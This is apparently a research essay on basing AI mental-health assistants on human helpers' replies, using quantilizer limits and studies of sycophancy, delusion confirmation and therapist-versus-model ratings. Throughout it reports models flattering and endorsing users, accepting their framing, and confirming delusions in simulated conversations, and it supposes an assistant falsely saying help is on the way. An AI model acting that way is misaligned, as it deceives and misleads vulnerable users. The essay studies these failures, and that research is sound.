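Even a perfect record of good helpers would describe a different job from an assistant's. Telephone crisis workers in the study of their wellbeing took about seven calls per shift and spent just under two hours talking. On average, two other crisis workers and two or three other people were in the building. Counselors meet clients at set times, and clients have to manage without them between sessions. An assistant has the advantage of being available at 3 a.m. and not getting tired. But a good counselor would end a conversation before its fifth hour, so the records would have no examples of what to say at that point.

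Human helpers can also bring in other people. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) reports that counselors sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration on 24.6% of 491 calls from people at imminent risk. If an assistant copied their words and told a user that help was on the way, it would be lying unless it could send someone. A designer must either give the assistant the helpers' powers or remove the replies that depend on them.

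Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes OpenAI's work to make emergency services easier to reach and to let users add trusted contacts. This goes some way toward the first option, but a trusted contact is different from a counselor who has met the user's family.

Helpers also often know the person they are helping. A therapist may realize that a client's joke about not being around next year is serious because she remembers what the client went through last winter. OpenAI describes recognizing risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge, since the signs can be subtle and spread across many messages. A transcript includes the therapist's reply to the joke but not her memories, so an imitator trained on transcripts may learn that alarm is a rare and random response to jokes.

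Some human helpers handle their limits badly. In *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), peer counselors continued sessions during crises beyond their training, when they should have referred the client to a professional. A baseline of peer counselors would lead an assistant to do the same.

Users also send messages that few counselors get. Someone might ask for help with a spreadsheet and mention halfway through that she hasn't slept for four days. One of OpenAI's examples is a user who says she likes talking to AIs more than to real people. Counselors know how to respond to clients who grow attached to them, but they have no experience answering as an AI.

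The same words may be safe from a person and unsafe from an assistant. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians to write seven yes-or-no tests for replies to people with psychosis. One test counts any actionable advice as a failure, because nobody has shown that language models can advise such people safely. A psychiatrist's ordinary advice would therefore fail if an assistant gave it. Under this standard, the helpers' rate of harm no longer limits the assistant's, because the proof of that limit assumes that a reply does the same harm whoever gives it.

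### Whose norms count

Reese and colleagues' tests were specific enough for two raters to agree well, with a kappa of 0.80, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Other experts may still not accept the tests, though. Another of the tests counts challenging a delusion as unsafe. OpenAI, which also consulted clinicians, published an example of a good reply to a frightened user who believed that aircraft were stealing his thoughts. The reply told him that this was impossible and suggested calming exercises, so it would probably fail both tests.

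Schools of therapy disagree in similar ways. The annotators in *PAIR-SAFE*'s dataset used the standards of motivational interviewing, which treat directing and advising clients as signs of low quality. By those standards, a counselor who tells the distressed user to write to her sister does worse than one who reflects her feelings back to her. The judge in *TherapyGym* uses a cognitive behavioral therapy scale that gives credit for setting an agenda and assigning homework. If a designer keeps only the highest-rated sessions, the choice of scale partly determines whether the assistant ever gives advice.

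Culture matters as well. *KMI* (2025) presents a set of motivational interviewing dialogues in Korean, which experts rated 4.17 out of 5 for how well they matched real situations in Korea. But a model generated the dialogues, so they only show its imitation of a good Korean counselor. A designer who wants a baseline for Korean users would still need records of real Korean helpers.

An average rate of harm can also hide large differences between groups. In the earlier English survey, about 5% of white patients reported lasting bad effects, compared with 12% of Asian patients and 10% of Black patients. Only 348 respondents were Asian and 159 were Black, so the exact figures are uncertain. If they are right, a 0.1-quantilizer over whole courses of treatment would limit the chance of lasting bad effects to about 50% for white patients and set no limit for Asian patients.

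Mixing helpers from many places, as OpenAI's network does, avoids relying on a single culture, but a quantilizer over the mixture could give users advice that few helpers where they live would give. Suppose a user asks whether to move out of her parents' home against their wishes. Most helpers in some countries would encourage her to go, while most in others would urge her to stay. The quantilizer would favor whichever answer scores higher, regardless of where she lives. Letting users choose their own community of helpers would be fairer, but each community would need its own measured rate of harm. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 in each of 20 communities would take 600,000 reviewed replies in total.

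## Human and AI replies compared side by side

Basing an assistant on human helpers makes sense only if their replies are safer than the AI replies they would replace, and if users don't lose too much from the change. In comparisons of human and AI replies to the same messages, the human replies contain less flattery, but raters often prefer the AI ones.

### How often humans and models take the user's side

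*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from 11 language models with human replies to 3,027 open-ended requests for personal advice. Nearly all the human replies were highly rated Reddit comments, and 39 came from professional advice columnists. GPT-4o sorted the replies by whether they explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Among replies that took an explicit position, 39% of the human ones endorsed the user's action. The models' rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged about 87%.

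Cheng and colleagues describe this gap as 48%, meaning 48 percentage points, but it is easy to misread as a relative figure. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, for example, uses the average over all three sets of messages in the study and describes chatbots as "49 percent more likely" than humans to affirm a user's view. On the advice questions, the models were more than twice as likely as humans to do so.

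Another set of messages came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. The researchers picked 2,000 posts whose top comment said the poster was wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The human rate is zero only because the posts were picked this way. A few helpers would presumably side with the poster in most disputes, and if 5% did, a 0.1-quantilizer could do so half the time. The last set had 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models took a position, they endorsed the action 47% of the time on average. Cheng and colleagues give no human rate for this set.

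Endorsement is often the right answer, such as when a user asks whether she was right to leave a violent partner. The human endorsement rate also depends on who is answering, since strangers on Reddit are probably blunter than friends or counselors. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised questions about the study in a letter to Science, which Simanaitis Says (2026) dates to July 2026. The researchers replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. They agreed that the right human baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play, such as adviser, editor or assistant, and that any single baseline is imperfect.

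The 39% figure leaves out replies that took no explicit position, but a quantilizer samples from those too. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes the counts. Humans explicitly endorsed the user's action in 369 of 2,989 replies, or 12%. The models did so in 11% to 40% of all their replies, averaging 25%. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, endorsed users about as often as humans did.

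If helpers endorsed every user 12% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer ranked by approval could endorse every user every time without breaking its guarantee, because the limit doesn't constrain behavior this common. If instead one user in eight had done something every helper would endorse, and no helper would endorse the rest, the quantilizer would endorse only that one in eight. These data can't distinguish the two cases because they include only one human answer per question. A designer would need answers from many helpers to the same question.

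*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ELEPHANT, a test that measures explicit endorsement as well as subtler ways of flattering users by protecting their self-image, such as accepting their framing. For example, someone who was nearly hit by a car while longboarding asks how to become more fearless, and the reply offers tips instead of pointing out that fear is useful. The researchers gave eight models the same 3,027 questions.

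The table combines their results with the endorsement counts. The last column gives the smallest q at which the limit guarantees that a quantilizer shows the behavior no more often than the tested models did.

| Behavior | Humans | Models | Limit at q = 0.5 | Smallest q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly endorsing the user's action | 12% | 25% | 25% | 0.49 |
| Offering emotional validation | 22% | 76% | 44% | 0.29 |
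| Using indirect language | 20% | 87% | 40% | 0.23 |
| Suggesting only ways to cope or think differently | 17% | 53% | 34% | 0.32 |
| Accepting the user's framing | 60% | 90% | None | 0.67 |

At q = 0.1, the guarantee doesn't limit any of these behaviors. To guarantee that the assistant does no worse than the tested models on all five, a designer would need a q of at least 0.67. With normally distributed scores, that setting gains only about 0.54 standard deviations over imitation, compared with 1.75 at q = 0.1.

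These are worst cases, and how close a quantilizer comes to them depends on the score. Cheng and colleagues found that the preference data developers use in training also reward sycophancy, so a score learned from such data would probably push the system toward these worst cases. Not all of the behaviors are faults, though. "I can tell how let down you feel" is emotional validation, and counselors probably offer it more often than Reddit users do, so a baseline of counselors would allow even more of it.

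### Newer models and the products people use

Sycophancy doesn't seem to be disappearing as models improve. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no significant trend among models released since 2024. Every model in that study gave users more considerations for their position than against it.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) applied parts of ELEPHANT to four recent models. They sent the same messages through each company's consumer website and through its API, the programming interface that developers and most researchers use. The table shows the share of results that counted as sycophantic, with four kinds of sycophancy combined.

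| Model | Consumer website | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

DeepSeek's reversal came from a test in which the model judged the same dispute as described by each side. It cleared both people of fault in 82.3% of disputes through the API, but in only 43% through the website. Klem and Peters couldn't determine what caused the differences. One possibility is that companies make the models in their consumer products warmer by adding instructions.

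A designer should compare the finished product's replies with the helpers' replies, since anything added after quantilizing can break the 1/q limit. For example, a company might carefully quantilize a model that imitates the helpers, then have another model rewrite each reply in a friendlier tone. If the rewriting turns questions into reassurance, reassurance can become more than 1/q times as common as it was among the helpers.

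Human helpers might also do badly on the two-sided test. A friend usually hears only one side of a dispute and might have supported the other person just as readily. Klem and Peters tested only models, so they have no human rate to compare with DeepSeek's 43%.

### What agreement does to people

The 2025 version of Cheng and colleagues' paper reported two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had sided against them, then read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behavior as either justified or unjustified. The table compares people who got the agreeing AI with those who got the disagreeing one.

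| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the AI's replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a disagreeing reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. In the live conversations, fewer than 10% of the agreeing model's messages mentioned the other person's perspective. They hardly ever included a question like "How might it have looked to her?", the reply that scored lowest in the example of the distressed user.

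An important limitation of the experiments is that no group talked to a neutral model, and the instructions for the disagreeing model described the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The agreeing model may have made people stubborn, or the disagreeing one may have made them unusually contrite. A good helper would probably do neither. The effect on what people actually do is less certain, because the main measures were intentions that participants reported right afterward, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that chatbots designed to be more sycophantic than usual did not polarize people's choices.

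The 2026 version added an experiment with 801 people to test an assumption behind the 1/q limit: that a reply does the same harm whoever gives it. Participants read identical replies, but the researchers told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People rated the supposedly human replies higher and trusted them more. However, the label did not significantly change how much an agreeing reply affected their judgment or their willingness to repair the relationship. This supports the assumption, at least for one reply to an imagined dispute.

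The experiments also help estimate how much a quantilizer ranked by approval would flatter people. In the live conversations, the agreeing model's replies scored 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the difference is about a third of a standard deviation. Suppose that helpers endorse the user in 12% of replies and that approval follows a bell curve, with endorsing replies a third of a standard deviation higher on average. A 0.1-quantilizer, which picks at random from the top tenth of replies by approval, would then endorse the user about 19% of the time, which is more often than the helpers do but less often than the models' 25% average.

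The true share could be higher. Some of the variation in ratings comes from differences between raters, and a score that predicts average approval would remove that part. If differences between raters caused three quarters of the variation in ratings, endorsements would make up about 28% of the top tenth.

Repeated use may have further effects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks either discussing personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or using no AI. People generally preferred advice from friends and family to advice from AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The effect is small, about 0.19 standard deviations, but it can't be attributed to the challenging AI's harshness because the comparison was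 with the neutral AI. The shift came from feeling understood by the AI rather than from becoming more certain.

### Where raters prefer AI replies

Anchoring an AI assistant to human helpers makes its replies worse if AI replies are better than human ones. Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026) compared therapists with an AI system built for clinical use in *Mind Companion*. They took 320 emotionally intense moments from 45 recorded sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which teaches people to make room for difficult feelings and act on their values. The system, which used GPT-5.2, wrote a reply at each moment, with relevant passages from therapy manuals in its instructions. Ten licensed therapists or psychiatrists and one graduate student then each rated ten pairs of replies without knowing which reply was the therapist's.

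| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Therapists | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.91 | 5.45 |
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 3.49 | 5.23 |
| Collaboration with the client | 3.28 | 5.41 |
| Absence of counterproductive elements | 3.38 | 5.10 |
| Overall | 3.52 | 5.30 |

The raters also judged 90% of GPT-5.2's replies consistent with ACT, compared with 38% of the therapists'. On these ratings, an assistant that simply imitated the therapists would score about 1.8 points out of 7 lower than GPT-5.2.

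Quantilizing could recover much of that. An AI judge rated all 320 moments and gave the therapists an average of 4.67 (standard deviation 1.23) and GPT-5.2 an average of 6.53. If the therapists' scores followed a bell curve, and replies to a single message varied as much as replies across all the moments, a 0.1-quantilizer using this judge would gain 1.75 standard deviations and average about 6.8. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the variation comes from differences between the moments, and the scale ends at 7. If half of the variance came from the moments, the quantilizer would average about 6.2 and close about four fifths of the gap with GPT-5.2. Higher ratings from the judge do not necessarily mean more benefit to the client.

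Kamber and colleagues cite a study in which raters gave chatbot replies higher marks than physicians' replies for both quality and empathy. In OpenAI's 2025 HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians, physicians who wrote answers without AI scored lower than the models. Physicians who were given model drafts improved on those from OpenAI's September 2024 models, but not on those from its April 2025 models. An assistant limited to what unaided physicians would write could therefore leave out a lot of useful medical information.

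### What the ratings leave out

Experts rated the therapists' replies only 3.52 out of 7, although the recordings came from a study that had found the therapy highly effective. The raters saw an AI-written summary of the session and up to ten earlier turns. They couldn't hear the therapist's tone or see a nod, and they hadn't spent an hour with the client. A reply like "And then?" may be excellent at the right moment but seem weak in a transcript.

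Length may also have influenced the ratings. GPT-5.2's replies averaged 84 words, and the therapists' 30. But a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, averaged 33 words and scored 6.23 with the AI judge, well above the therapists' 4.67, so length alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. The comparison isn't conclusive because the human experts never rated GPT-4.1-mini, and the therapists' replies varied much more in length. Many of them must have been very short, even though Kamber and colleagues had removed those under 30 characters.

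The system also had the therapist's earlier replies to build on. A skilled therapist may have spent 20 minutes guiding the client before the AI took over. Kamber and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflated the system's scores, and that rating single replies can't reveal its worst behavior.

Warmth can mislead raters too. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a trauma treatment in which patients deliberately revisit a frightening memory. On a scale from 0 to 1, a panel of AI judges gave the models 0.91 to 1.00 for acknowledging the patient's feelings. But in the most severe scenarios, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness. They tended to calm or reassure the patient, which interrupts the exposure that is supposed to help.

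A baseline of exposure therapists would help with this problem, since they know when to let a patient stay with a memory. But if the score measured immediate comfort, a quantilizer would filter out many of the replies that make exposure therapy work. The designer would need a score based on later symptoms, or a q close to 1.

Clinical trials measure symptoms directly. Suhas and colleagues cite an analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 participants, in which chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19. The analysis found no substantial effect on either three months later. *Embodied Empathy* (Ye, Phang and colleagues, 2026) cites more favorable analyses, in which early chatbots reduced depression about as much as traditional psychotherapy did. Those chatbots followed scripted decision trees, so the results are weak evidence about current models. We therefore know how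 many rating points would be lost by anchoring an assistant to human helpers, but not how much users' symptoms would be affected.

### Studies that favor therapists

Some comparisons have favored human therapists. Ye and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Scholich and colleagues compared general-purpose chatbots with licensed therapists. The therapists drew people out and kept asking about their problems, while the chatbots reassured too much and gave advice too early. These results seem to conflict with the high marks for collaboration in *Mind Companion*, perhaps because Kamber and colleagues had explicitly instructed their system to encourage the client's own choices. If so, better instructions can fix some of the chatbots' faults without a human baseline.

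Moore and colleagues (2025) found more dangerous faults in models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. According to Kamber and colleagues, these included poor handling of suicidal thoughts and inappropriate responses to delusions and mania. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on similar problems in simulated 16-turn conversations. The simulated users became increasingly distressed, and in half of the comparisons they also held a delusional belief, such as that an AI was sentient or that they had a spiritual mission.

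| Model | Turns in which it confirmed the delusion |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Under 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B | 53% to 61% |

The open models recognized distress about as often whether or not the user was delusional, but they were much less likely to suggest that a delusional user seek help. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B responded to self-harm with a safety message in an ordinary conversation, but agreed with the user when the same behavior was described as spiritually meaningful. Telling the models to assess the user's distress before replying did not reduce how often they confirmed delusions.

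The failures came from accepting the user's premises over many turns, not from validating her emotions. An assistant can acknowledge that someone is frightened without agreeing that her neighbors are spying on her. Designers therefore have reason to worry more about accepting the user's framing than about warmth. The human baseline also limits this behavior the least, since people accepted the user's framing in 60% of the answers in the ELEPHANT data. Crisis counselors and psychiatrists would presumably do so less often with delusional users, but Aquilina and colleagues did not include human replies.

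A designer who wants to train the imitator on helpers' replies and control its sampling will probably start with an open model, but the open models did much worse than the two closed ones. Fine-tuning on helpers might correct this, but only if the helpers' records include enough conversations with delusional users.

Other training has apparently already reduced this kind of harm in the newer closed models, which also weakens the case for using human helpers to prevent it. Flattery has been more persistent, but it is also common among humans, so the 1/q limit does less to prevent it.

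### Keeping the model's knowledge

An assistant might know more than human helpers and not run out of patience, and a baseline should preserve both advantages. Patience is easier to preserve than knowledge, because a quantilizer can rarely mention facts that few helpers know. Preserving patience is easier still if the baseline consists of replies that clinicians wrote when they were rested.

One option is to anchor only the assistant's manner. The designer would sort replies into types, such as asking a question, validating a feeling, giving information, challenging the user or taking her side. If H(m) is the share of helpers' replies of type m, and Q(m) is the assistant's share, the designer would require

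Q(m) ≤ H(m)/q

for every type, and let the assistant write the best reply it can within the type it has chosen.

Suppose a user mentions two medicines that interact dangerously. Helpers give information in 15% of their replies to such messages, but only one reply in 1,000 mentions the interaction. A 0.1-quantilizer over complete replies could mention it at most 1% of the time. If only the manner of the reply were anchored at q = 0.1, the assistant could give information every time, including a mention of the interaction.

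The protection is also weaker. The 1/q limit would still cover harm that depends only on the type of reply, such as the harm from taking the user's side too often, but not harm from the content. For example, an assistant could stay within the helpers' share of informative replies and fill those replies with misleading facts about the user's sister. Separate checks could catch some factual errors, but not unforeseen ones.

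It is unclear how much of the AI advantage such an anchor would keep. In *Mind Companion*, GPT-5.2's lead over the therapists was largest in collaboration, at 2.1 points, and smallest in understanding, at 1.5. Collaboration is largely a matter of manner, so an anchor on manner could remove the AI's largest advantage. However, the experts judged short written excerpts of spoken therapy, which may have hidden how the therapists collaborated.

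The HealthBench results suggest that much of the medical advantage comes from content. Physicians who could edit a model's draft scored higher than those who wrote alone, though they were free to change its tone. A more direct test would give counselors a list of relevant facts before they reply, then compare their replies with a model's. If the gap in ratings nearly disappeared, anchoring the model's manner to that of human helpers would do little harm. If the gap remained, designers would still have to find out whether the model's manner helps clients or merely appeals to raters.
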